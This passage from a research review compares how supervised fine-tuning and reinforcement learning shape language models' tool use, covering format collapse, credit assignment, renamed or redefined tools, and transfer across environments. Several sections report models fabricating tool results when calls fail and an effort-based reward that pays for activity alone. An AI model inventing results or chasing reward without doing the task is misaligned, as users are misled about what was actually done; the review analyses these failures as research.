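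To check whether SFT had simply taught the less natural tag, the researchers repeated it with the tool-code tag. During RL the model then used the native tag in 5.4% of its responses, although no SFT example had contained it, and the tool-code tag in only 1.8%. In both experiments, the tag that SFT had not taught reappeared during RL. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model holds competing formats, and that SFT makes one of them more likely without removing the rest. They also note that the native tag is a single token while the tool-code tag takes several, which may make the native tag easier for RL to reinforce.

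*ParaVT* reports another test relevant to the control-token explanation. It blocked the direct RL updates to structural tokens, so that training rewarded or penalised only the content between them. If direct reinforcement of those tokens were the whole problem, the format should have held, but the format reward, a score for well-formed structure, slipped from 0.13 to 0.11 after 11 steps. This is only weak evidence against Hao and colleagues' explanation, because the run was short, the format was already poor, and all tokens share the same parameters, so updates to the content can also change the structural tokens. *ParaVT* also covers only one kind of tool and doesn't repeat the full training with different random seeds.

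### When good calls get the blame

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) offers an explanation based on how RL assigns credit. It describes training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve maths problems with a tool. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a comparison model without tools. The model kept calling its tool about as often as before, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully.

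In the usual multi-turn form of GRPO, as in the basic one, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a tool call that works gets negative credit if a later mistake spoils the answer. The credits are scaled to balance out across all the turns in a group of attempts, but they need not balance across the tokens that make up tool calls. The paper shows that the total credit on those tokens is proportional to

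```
tool-call tokens per turn in correct attempts
  - tool-call tokens per turn in incorrect attempts
```

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Three are correct, each with two turns and 20 tool-call tokens per turn. The fourth is wrong, with four turns and 40 tool-call tokens per turn. Normalising rewards over the ten turns gives each correct attempt an advantage of about +0.82 and the incorrect one about −1.22. The correct attempts' 120 tool-call tokens contribute about +98 in total, while the incorrect attempt's 160 contribute about −196. The net effect is to discourage the tool calls, although three of the four attempts succeeded.

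Retries make this imbalance more likely. A model often calls the tool again after a failed call, and the paper found more retries in incorrect attempts. If the final answer is wrong, even a retry that fixes the error gets negative credit. Longer attempts also count for more in this form of GRPO because it averages over tokens. The paper reports that this weighting turned positive credit for tool calls into negative credit in 73.6% of batches.

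Their method, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, raises the advantages of all the tool-call tokens for a prompt by the same amount when their average is negative, so that the average becomes zero. It also compares the rewards of attempts that used the tool with those of attempts that answered directly, and adjusts the choice between the two accordingly. It then replays calls from earlier successful attempts for the model to reproduce. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks was 4.61 percentage points higher than with multi-turn GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and 3.61 points higher for the 3-billion one. Since replay is a form of SFT, some of the gain could come from the stabilising effect that Hao and colleagues observed. However, the paper reports, from experiments that removed parts of the method, that the credit adjustments and the replay play complementary roles.

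Hao and colleagues describe control tokens that get too much reinforcement, whereas *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes tool-call tokens that get negative credit overall. Both could be true of the same run if the markers gained probability while the names and arguments between them lost it. The expected result would be roughly an opening marker followed by nothing. This is a guess, and testing it would require measuring credit separately for the markers and the contents. The failures may also have different causes, because one model stopped making valid calls, another made worse ones, and the video model changed its syntax.

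Under each explanation, a reward for the final outcome does little to preserve the form of a tool call. Each remedy therefore adds some direct pressure on the call or its structure. Yang and colleagues, for example, used an extra reward for closing tags.

### Misreading the format

A format failure can lead a tester to underestimate a model. Someone who tried the collapsed Qwen2.5 model only in its familiar template would conclude that it couldn't use tools. Decoding settings can mislead in the same way. With the full *ParaVT* training, about 14% of the responses sampled during RL contained a tool call, but the finished model called its tool on more than 99% of test questions under greedy decoding. The two figures come from different questions and settings, so decoding may not explain the whole gap.

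The opposite error is to mistake correct format for competence. Yang and colleagues gave the same training to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model with a weaker tendency to use tools. It made no tool calls in 520 steps, but its format stayed nearly perfect throughout, so a check on format alone would have passed almost everything it wrote.

The problem may also not show up in task accuracy. Under ordinary GRPO, the Qwen3-VL model went from 2.5 tool calls per response to almost none within seven steps, because it could answer many questions from the overview frames that came with each video. Its scores on the test benchmarks barely changed. The researchers then varied the number of overview frames from 4 to 64, so that some questions were hard to answer without the tool. Similarly, training a model to consult documentation may require some requests that it gets wrong if it relies on memory.

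## What happens when names, documentation or argument formats change

The direct way to test whether a model follows a tool's documentation is to train the model and then edit the tool. Such an edit, called an interface perturbation, is a controlled change to the tool's names, documentation, argument format or list of alternatives, after which the tester works out the correct answer again. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model in two ways and tested both versions on more than a dozen changes. Their tools are simulated and take structured calls, not typed commands.

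### Twelve tools for looking up places

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and built a simulated service on a database of places in Beijing. Its twelve tools look up facts about a place, calculate the distance between two points, or return a discounted ticket price. The main lookups go only from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number, and from phone number to name. So to find the coordinates for a phone number, the model has to get the name from `caller_id_lookup` and pass it to `search_map_coordinates`. Each question takes one to six calls.

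Random strings replace the real place names and phone numbers, and the training and test questions draw on separate parts of the database, so the model can't answer from memory. In both training and testing, the prompt lists every tool with its description and parameters, so the model has the new documentation.

One copy of the model went through 800 steps of SFT on 6,050 samples, with all of its parameters free to change. Another went through 280 steps of GRPO, with this reward:

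```
reward = 0.8 × (answer correct) + 0.2 × (format correct)
```

On 880 test questions with unedited tools, the untuned model answered 29.3% correctly, the SFT model 82.3% and the GRPO model 91.4%. By this measure both kinds of training had taught the model to use the tools. (With 880 questions, chance alone can move a score by two or three points, and the paper gives no results from repeated training runs, so small differences below mean little.)

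For most of the edits to names and descriptions, the researchers changed only one of the twelve tools, either the distance tool, the coordinates tool or the tool for adult ticket prices. Most questions don't need the edited tool, so a modest drop in overall accuracy can hide a large drop on the questions that do.

### New names for the same tools

The smallest edit renamed the JSON key that holds a call's parameters from `args` to `arguments`. (The paper's main text describes the change the other way round, but its appendix shows this direction.) The prompt stated the new format. No model lost more than a point. The untuned model scored 31.8%, the SFT model 81.6% and the GRPO model 92.4%.

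Lv and colleagues meant this change to test whether a model understands how to pass parameters or only fills in a memorised template. But `arguments` is a common key in tool-call formats, so the model had probably written it many times before this training. Two early GRPO checkpoints gained about eight points from the change, which fits that explanation. The test also changed only one key, a small part of the format, whereas Hao and colleagues' SFT model scored zero when the whole template changed.

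The researchers next changed the tools' names, using a paraphrase (`get_adult_cost_by_name` became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`), an inserted word or character (`get_1_adult_cost_by_name`), or a random identifier (`Tool_r6t7`). The descriptions still explained what each tool did, so these changes should not affect a model that works from the documentation. The table gives the percentage of all 880 questions answered correctly.

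| New name | Tool edited | Untuned | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Paraphrase | Distance | 27.6 | 81.6 | 91.4 |
| Paraphrase | Coordinates | 24.1 | 75.5 | 91.7 |
| Paraphrase | Adult price | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Inserted word | Distance | 28.3 | 81.7 | 91.1 |
| Inserted word | Coordinates | 30.3 | 81.6 | 89.8 |
| Inserted word | Adult price | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
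| Random identifier | Distance | 22.5 | 60.2 | 87.8 |
| Random identifier | Coordinates | 23.2 | 68.4 | 91.0 |
| Random identifier | Adult price | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

Most of these edits barely affected the GRPO model. Random identifiers lowered the SFT model's score by 14 to 22 points, and inserting a single "1" into a name lowered it by 15. Completely paraphrasing the same name lowered it by only four. The rate of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17.3% with the inserted character but only to 4.8% with the paraphrase, which suggests that when the new name begins like the old one, the model continues with the string it learned in training.

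In one example, the coordinates tool had been renamed `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the SFT model called `search_map_coordinates` and got an error. It then made up coordinates for the place and passed them to the distance tool as if it had looked them up.

If command-line tools behave the same way, renaming `--no-browser` to `--no-open-browser` could cause more errors than renaming it to `--headless`. The pattern is not consistent, though, since inserting words into the names of the other two tools did almost no harm.

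### Old names with new meanings

A harder test keeps the familiar name and changes what the tool is for. In the price version, the description of `get_adult_cost_by_name` now said that it calculated only service fees and ruled out its old use. A new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, gave the ticket price. As with the edited LangGraph tool in which `up` and `dev` are swapped, a model that relies on the name gets a wrong answer and possibly no error message.

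Two other edits also changed the documented behaviour. One gave the price tools different discounts, and the other reversed the direction of the lookups, so a name returned a phone number instead of coordinates.

| Change in the documentation | Tool edited | Untuned | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Old use forbidden | Distance | 22.8 | 51.6 | 68.2 |
| Old use forbidden | Coordinates | 19.1 | 57.0 | 73.5 |
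| Old use forbidden | Adult price | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Multiplier 0.5 becomes 0.1 | Adult price | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Multiplier 0.2 becomes 0.1 | Child price | 30.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 |
| Order of lookups reversed | Several | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The losses from a forbidden use are easier to judge by comparison with a tool that doesn't work at all. In a separate test, Lv and colleagues made each of the three tools return nothing, again with a working substitute available. The SFT model then scored 57.7% for distance, 62.2% for coordinates and 45.8% for prices. It scored lower on all three with the forbidden tools, so the new descriptions did not visibly help it find the substitute. The GRPO model scored 69.2%, 68.3% and 50.0% when the tools returned nothing. It scored 64.3% with the forbidden price tool, clearly above the 50.0%, so it must often have found the right substitute. With the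 forbidden distance tool, it did no better than when the tool returned nothing.

A model could notice the new text and still fail. In one failed attempt, the description of the distance tool had been replaced with a notice that the tool returns the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. The model repeated this in its reasoning, called the tool anyway, and gave the user its result, 300.0.

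The discount test produced a similar case. The price tool returns a discounted price and the user asks for the original one, so the model has to divide by the multiplier in the tool's description. Given a discounted price of 18.8, the SFT model correctly wrote that the multiplier was 0.1, but then calculated 18.8 / 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. It had copied the new multiplier into its reasoning, but 94 is the result of dividing by 0.2, the multiplier for child tickets in training. (The paper attributes the error to the old adult multiplier of 0.5, but that would give 37.6.) The GRPO model's performance did not drop on either discount.

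Both models did badly when the lookups ran backwards. Between step 40 and step 280 of GRPO, accuracy on the original tools rose from 54.0% to 91.4%, while accuracy on the reversed tools rose only from 37.4% to 43.6%. Most of the gain on the original tools therefore depended on the order in which the model had learned to call them. After 200, 400 and 600 steps of SFT, the model scored between 13% and 17% on the reversed tools, below the 20.2% it scored with no training.

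The figures for reversal are less reliable than the direction of the effect. The SFT model's score rose from 15.1% to 39.7% in its last 200 steps, although its ordinary accuracy hardly changed, and the paper doesn't explain why. A summary table elsewhere also gives different losses for the same test. The reversal changed some tool names too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

Another edit shows that a model can disregard documentation without lowering its score. The researchers added tools such as `get_tel_by_name`, which does in one call what previously took two. The SFT model's accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, so it looks robust, but it kept making two calls because that still worked. It used the new tools in only about 1% of its calls or fewer, compared with 6% to 28% for the untuned model and 4% to 15% for the GRPO model.

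### Symbolic anchoring

Lv and colleagues use the term "symbolic anchoring" for the SFT model's tendency to choose tools by memorised names instead of by their descriptions. They think the GRPO model, by contrast, had learned to use the descriptions. The results support much of this interpretation, but the comparison with the untuned model complicates it. The table below shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept when the researchers edited the adult price tool.

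| Change to the adult price tool | Untuned | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted character in the name | 99.6% | 81.4% | 99.5% |
| Random identifier | 73.6% | 81.2% | 86.7% |
| Old use forbidden | 70.2% | 49.6% | 70.4% |
| Multiplier changed | 95.3% | 83.7% | 101.0% |

Three of these edits hurt the SFT model much more than the untuned one, as one would expect if SFT had tied the model to the old name and the old arithmetic. Random identifiers were an exception. They already reduced the untuned model's accuracy by about a quarter, and the SFT model lost no more than that on average across the three tools. The model already preferred meaningful names before fine-tuning, and GRPO seems to have weakened that preference.

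With the price tool forbidden, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the SFT model and 9 for the untuned model, but the untuned model started at only 29%. How the GRPO model compares with the untuned model depends on the measure. It lost three times as many points (27), but kept the same share of its original accuracy as the untuned model did.

A test that changed all the names at once gives stronger evidence for anchoring. The researchers turned the service into a medical one, replacing places with clinics and tickets with check-ups. Each of the twelve tools had a counterpart that worked the same way, so the change was closer to a complete renaming than to a new set of tools. The untuned model kept 91% of its accuracy and the GRPO model 96%, but the SFT model kept only 72%.

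The paper also claims that SFT models become more brittle as training goes on, but its detailed results are mixed. With random identifiers, the share of accuracy that the SFT model kept rose between step 200 and step 800 for two of the three tools. For the coordinates tool, it rose from 64% to 83%. The GRPO model declined more steadily. It kept 92% of its accuracy at step 40 and 75% at step 280 with the forbidden distance tool, and the share fell by more than ten points for each of the other two tools. It still outperformed the SFT model at the end, but more training had made it rely more on the old names.

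Lv and colleagues suggest that GRPO does better because penalties for failed attempts force a model to study the descriptions. But the reward didn't require this, since a model that had memorised the twelve names would have earned full reward in training. Two other differences between the training runs could account for some of the gap. The SFT examples were demonstrations in which every call succeeded, whereas the GRPO model made its own calls and was trained on failures as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also thirty times smaller for GRPO, so GRPO may have changed the model's earlier behaviour less.

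The models' responses to error messages fit both explanations. In one test, the old tool returned an error that named its replacement. The untuned model usually switched straight away, scoring between 0.72 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 means immediate adaptation. The GRPO model scored at least 0.99 for each tool. The SFT model scored only 0.12 to 0.32, so SFT had made the model worse at adapting than it was before tuning.

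In another test, the distance tool rejected a call with an error message that it now required `mode=3`. The GRPO model repeated the call with the new value, while the SFT model invented a meaning for the new mode and called an unrelated tool. Command-line programs often reject an outdated flag and name the current one in the error message, so a model that ignores these messages loses its easiest way to adapt to a new version.

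### Rewording the request

GRPO does not perform best in every test. Lv and colleagues also rewrote the users' questions while keeping the tools the same. They made some questions vaguer or more colloquial. For example, a plain request for a distance in metres became a question about the "meter gap" between two places. They surrounded other questions with small talk.

| Questions | Untuned | SFT | GRPO |
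|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Blurred | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |

The SFT model kept 95% of its accuracy on blurred questions, while the GRPO model kept 82%. With padding, they kept 91% and 67%. The GRPO model also fell behind in absolute accuracy, although it had started nine points ahead. So a model can cope well with changed documentation but badly with changed wording, and testing only one of these would rank the two models in the wrong order for the other.

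The paper doesn't explain this reversal. The untuned model had a worse version of the same weakness and kept less than half its accuracy on padded questions. If GRPO changed the model less than SFT did, it may have preserved this weakness along with the useful habit of heeding error messages. That is a guess, and testing it would require comparing an SFT run and a GRPO run that changed the model by the same amount.

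### Requests that no tool can satisfy

Some edits leave no correct call to make, because the researchers either removed necessary details from the question or made a tool fail permanently with no substitute available. The right response is then to say that the task can't be done. Another language model read the transcripts and judged whether each model had refused.

When a tool failed permanently, the untuned model refused 12.2% of the time and the fully trained SFT model 0.2%. In one example, the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable, and the SFT model answered that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The GRPO model usually detected the problem but often answered anyway. In one attempt, it wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable, proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters", and gave that as its answer. In another, it correctly answered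 that the distance couldn't be calculated.

Lv and colleagues call this failure boundary blindness, and they attribute it in the GRPO model to the reward. Every training question had an answer, so a refusal was always wrong and could score at most the 0.2 for format. A well-formatted guess with probability p of being right scores 0.2 + 0.8p on average, which is more than a refusal can score whenever p is above zero. SFT didn't teach the model to refuse either, because its demonstrations contained no refusals. When the researchers added some, the refusal rate rose above 99%, so the missing examples were probably the main cause for SFT.

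A recipe like NVIDIA's could produce the same habit, because it supplies a reference command even for requests that have no correct one. Training on such pairs would reward a model for issuing a command but not for pointing out the conflict. The habit would matter most after an update that removed a flag without replacing it.

Lv and colleagues replaced the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service and trained both models again. They report the same patterns, including SFT's near-zero refusal rate. This makes it less likely that the failures are artefacts of the simulation, though the evidence still comes from a single base model of modest size.

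### Models tested as released

Other researchers have edited tools without fine-tuning the model first. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses RoTBench, a benchmark with 105 test cases that measures whether a model picks the right tool from a list. It can corrupt tool names to different degrees while leaving the descriptions intact. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

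| Tool names | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4 | 49.5 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Slightly misspelled | 13.3 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 37.1 |
| Meaningless | 11.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Shuffled among the tools | 21.9 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 48.6 |

Three of the four models scored at least sixteen points lower when a few letters were wrong. Qwen2.5-3B scored no lower, but it was rarely right even without the errors.

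The last row shows that shuffled names did less damage than misspelled or meaningless ones. This is harder to explain, because if the models chose by name alone, shuffled names should do the most damage by leading them straight to the wrong tool. Lee and colleagues conclude that models benefit from plausible names even when the names are wrong. They also found that renaming tools to suit a model could raise its score above the original.

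Some of the errors may occur when the model writes the tool's name, not when it chooses the tool. A model may pick the right tool from its description and then fail to reproduce an odd name, perhaps because it corrects the misspelling. A result with the original names supports this: when constrained decoding allowed Qwen2.5-7B to write only names from the list, its score rose from 49.5% to 78.1%. Llama3.1-8B gained much less, rising from 58.1% to 64.8%, so miswritten names can't be the whole explanation.

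Accuracy also depends on which other tools the model is offered. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) made small edits to the tools offered to Qwen3.5-9B in 300 dialogues from the DICE-BENCH benchmark. Accuracy fell by 0.047, or about 14 dialogues, when they added a second tool with an overlapping description. It fell by 0.013 when they edited the descriptions, for instance by adding outdated examples, and by 0.007 when they renamed and reordered parameters. All three edits together lowered accuracy by 0.050.

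The two smaller figures are hard to distinguish from zero because they amount to only four dialogues and two dialogues, and the model's score on the unedited tools varied between 0.757 and 0.767 across runs. Each dialogue originally came with a single tool, so adding the distractor gave the model a choice of tools for the first time. Adding one more tool to a list of twenty might have a much smaller effect.

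In the main run with all three edits, 22 dialogues went from right to wrong, and 20 of the failed calls were invalid or incomplete, so the model doesn't seem to have simply picked the wrong tool. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, dropped only from 0.865 to 0.840 on a different benchmark, even though the edits there were more aggressive.

These two studies show that models can be fragile without any narrow fine-tuning by the researchers. They can't show what narrow fine-tuning does, because they tested models only as released and so measured the loss before fine-tuning but not after it. A released model's losses could come from its size, from the names that were common in its original training data, or from the tool training that its developer gave it. A loss measured only after fine-tuning doesn't show that the fine-tuning caused it, either. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B on a new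 tool, replaces the tool's names with meaningless ones and sees accuracy fall by a third. In Lee and colleagues' test, the released model's accuracy fell by more than that, from 49.5% to 28.1%.

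## Whether training on one set of tools carries over to others

A model can cope with a renamed tool and still be no better at using any other tool, because the renamed tool does the same job as before. Researchers have to test the model on tools it has never used to find out whether training has taught it more general skills, such as reading descriptions closely or checking results.

### Five environments

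Xi and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, each in one of five text environments, and then tested each in all five. In WebShop, an agent shops for a product with the actions `search` and `click`. In SearchQA, it answers questions with `search` and `answer`. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. ALFWorld is a simulated household where the agent opens, heats and cleans things, and BabyAI is a grid world where it moves around and picks things up. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

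| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.44 points in the others. For the 3B model, the gains were about 51 and 3.32 points.

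More than half of the 7B model's net gain in unfamiliar environments came from BabyAI. Without BabyAI, the average gain would be about 1.7 points. The 3B model's gains were spread more evenly. Xi and colleagues think that skills transfer easily to BabyAI because it requires little background knowledge. But BabyAI is also the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, so an agent can use what it has learned about planning without knowing the commands.

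ALFWorld is at the other extreme: it returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action, which gives the agent no hint of what would have worked. Training in SearchQA lowered the 7B model's ALFWorld score by almost ten points.

The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the 7B model gained 18.5 points. Both environments have a `search` action, and the model had learned something about how to use it. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the user's whole request into the shop's search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. Training in WebShop added only 2.1 points in SearchQA, so sharing an action does not guarantee strong transfer.

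The worst result came from training on BabyAI and testing on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues argue that the score dropped because the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions during training and then struggled to produce valid actions without it. When they trained an agent in TextCraft and then in BabyAI, its WebShop score also fell, from 38.3 to 23.0.

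But the 3B model's results contradict this explanation. The same BabyAI training raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, the largest gain that model made in any unfamiliar environment. If the list created a harmful dependence, some sign of it should appear at both sizes. The loss could be specific to the larger model or to one bad training run. Averaging over eight attempts reduces chance variation in testing but not in training.

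Poor transfer between environments doesn't prove that a model has memorised its commands. The 7B model trained only on easy WebShop tasks went from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones, so it had learned something that applied well beyond its training tasks, though perhaps only within WebShop. Understanding can also be specific to one tool, and a programmer who understands Git thoroughly may be hardly any better at Docker. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that training a small model on one narrow set of actions will teach it to use others.

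The trained agents did not always use their tools, even in the environment where they were trained. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the agents' failures in SearchQA. It classified 23.8% of failures by agents trained on SearchQA as guessing or fabrication, a category that includes answering from memory instead of searching. The share was about the same (21.2%) for agents trained elsewhere.

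### The same tool in a new subject

Other studies report broader transfer, but they differ greatly in what was new in the test. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on new subjects with the same tool. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, then tested them on three question sets that go beyond mathematics: GPQA (graduate-level science), TheoremQA (problems that call for a theorem) and WebInstruct (subjects including biology, business and philosophy). The table gives the average of the three scores.

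| Model size | Untrained, no interpreter | Untrained, with interpreter | After RL on mathematics, with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.7 | 38.7 | 53.2 |
| 32B | 51.8 | 46.6 | 62.0 |

At first the interpreter made both models worse. After training on mathematics alone, they did better with it than they originally had without it. In one chemistry example, a model calculates the pressures in a mixture of gases and runs code to check them against the equilibrium constant. Three other 7B models trained with an interpreter by different RL methods scored between 48.9 and 52.1, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on any one of them.

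However, the models used the same interpreter in every subject, with the same tags around each call and the same way of submitting an answer. They had also seen a lot of Python before this training. The equivalent for LangGraph would be a model that learns the command-line tool on requests about chatbots and then handles requests about data pipelines. That is useful, but a model could do it with a memorised set of flags.

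Some of the improvement probably came from learning the format. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the untrained 7B model's score fell from 51.9 to 18.0 when it was given the interpreter, so it probably wasn't calling the tool properly. When Chen and colleagues trained a model that had no earlier instruction tuning, its score for correct formatting rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Some of the improvement may also have come from better reasoning. The benchmark table doesn't include a model trained by RL on the same mathematics without an interpreter, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using the tool better and how much from solving problems better.

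Chen and colleagues credit the transfer partly to their standardised template. When they trained a version without it, the score fell by 12.2 points on WebInstruct and by 13.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Because the two drops were similar, the template seems to help the model learn in general, with no special benefit for new subjects.

### From the terminal to function calls

In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether training in a terminal carries over to other interfaces. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models, using only SFT, on 6,000 recordings of another model, Kimi K2.6, successfully completing terminal tasks that ranged from debugging to system administration. They then tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks, as well as BFCL v4, which tests structured function calls, and VitaBench, which tests tool use over several turns of conversation.

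| Benchmark | 32B before | 32B after | Gain at 32B | Gain at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4 | 33.4 | +30.0 | +8.4 |
| BFCL v4 | 46.7 | 58.0 | +11.3 | +7.0 |
| VitaBench | 15.4 | 27.0 | +11.6 | +1.1 |

This is the best evidence here that training on typed commands can help a model use other kinds of tools. Memorising shell commands alone would not explain an improvement on function calls, which have different syntax and names.

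But the training covered much more than a single tool. A terminal gives access to many programs, and Hua and colleagues deliberately varied the subject, the skills required and the type of work. The recordings also show a stronger model planning, recovering from errors and keeping track of a long task. The fine-tuned model could pick up those habits without learning to read tool descriptions more closely. One check would be to fine-tune the same model on an equal number of Kimi's recordings that involve no terminal. If BFCL scores rose just as much, the improvement would not depend on terminal use.

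The gain also depended heavily on the model's size. The 8B model improved by only 1.1 points on VitaBench. A developer who fine-tunes a small model for a new tool, as NVIDIA does with its 9-billion-parameter Nemotron, can't count on the transfer seen at 32B.

The training also did not make the large model reliable in the terminal itself. Hua and colleagues used an automated judge to classify its failures, and 23% were mainly repetitions of the same step. The figure was at most 7% for the four stronger models they examined.

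### Office work to software engineering

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model in these studies, on 363 long office tasks. The tasks involve spreadsheets, calendars, browsers, file systems and terminals, which the model reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A typical successful attempt takes 30 to 40 turns. The researchers first used SFT on recordings of Kimi K2.6, then RL with an algorithm closely related to GRPO. They kept the tasks and graders of five outside benchmarks out of training.

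| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks of the same kind | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across applications) | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to software projects) | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (simulated customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (function calls) | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (terminal tasks) | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

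The outside benchmarks set new tasks, but not always with new tools. The model gained most on Toolathlon, but the training environment was partly modelled on Toolathlon and reused some of its servers and schemas. Training also included terminal work, so the command line in Terminal-Bench 2 was familiar. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the other benchmarks also share some tool interfaces with their training tasks. The SWE-Bench Pro result is more impressive because the training set contained no software engineering, but even that benchmark differed from training mainly in its tasks rather than its tools.

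The reward complicates the interpretation further. Each task has a list of criteria, and the basic reward is the share that the agent satisfies. Few early attempts satisfied many, so the researchers set a minimum reward for effort. If an agent meets less than half of the criteria, it gets either its real score or this amount, whichever is higher:

```
effort = 0.05 × (number of tool calls, up to 6)
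       + 0.05 if the attempt ends normally
       + 0.05 if it uses more than three different tools
```

An agent that makes six calls to four tools, ends normally and accomplishes nothing therefore earns 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40. It would earn no more by meeting four of ten criteria. This scoring rewards activity directly, and a model that has learned to keep trying could score higher on any long benchmark. In an earlier evaluation of the same model, its score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%, perhaps partly for this reason. Mehta and colleagues point out that greater effort is a less likely explanation for the rise from 25.0% to 35.1% on finance tasks, because the original model was already completing some of them.

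Over 731 matched attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the share in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% before training to 73.3% after. The trained model also reread less information, and its patches were about a quarter as long. Training did not directly reward running tests or keeping patches short. In one held-out task, the original model wrote a partial catalogue of 44 books, read its own file back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

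Habits like these would be useful with almost any tool. A model that checks whether the LangGraph server has started is better than one that assumes it has, whatever the subcommand is called. But a model that checks may still not know which flag to use. None of the five benchmark scores isolates the ability to read unfamiliar documentation. On BFCL-V4, the model improved at multi-turn tasks but got slightly worse in two other categories, one of which measures hallucination.

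The researchers ran the full training only once and can't say how much SFT and RL each contributed. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was two or three tasks out of 89. Continuing RL for a second and third pass over the same 363 tasks made the model worse, which they interpret as overfitting. Still, scores rose on every outside benchmark, and *Agent-World* (2026) reports consistent gains for an 8-billion-parameter model on search, coding and terminal-use benchmarks. It infers that its model learned transferable strategies instead of tricks for particular benchmarks. The higher scores fit that view, but they don't show which strategies the model learned.

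### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The model in *CLI-Universe* improved on unfamiliar interfaces after SFT alone, which fits poorly with the popular slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". The slogan comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions with compass words such as "north" and "southwest", but in the test it had to use words such as "left" and "right". In a card game, it had to make 24 from four cards using arithmetic. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the current rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the card game and of correct single steps in navigation, both under the new rules.

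| Task | Starting model | After further SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |

The navigation result resembles the problem of renamed commands, and it shows a large difference between SFT and RL. But Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that had already had some SFT, which they found necessary to stabilise the output format, so the experiment compares a lot of SFT with some SFT followed by RL. The RL setup also let the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. In the card game, RL gained only three or four points, so most of its advantage came from avoiding the damage that SFT did.

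Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that SFT's failure to generalize comes mainly from the training data. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In ordinary SFT, every prompt called the four moves up, down, left and right. They then tested the models with prompts that renamed the moves as letters, numbers or an arbitrary mixture of symbols.

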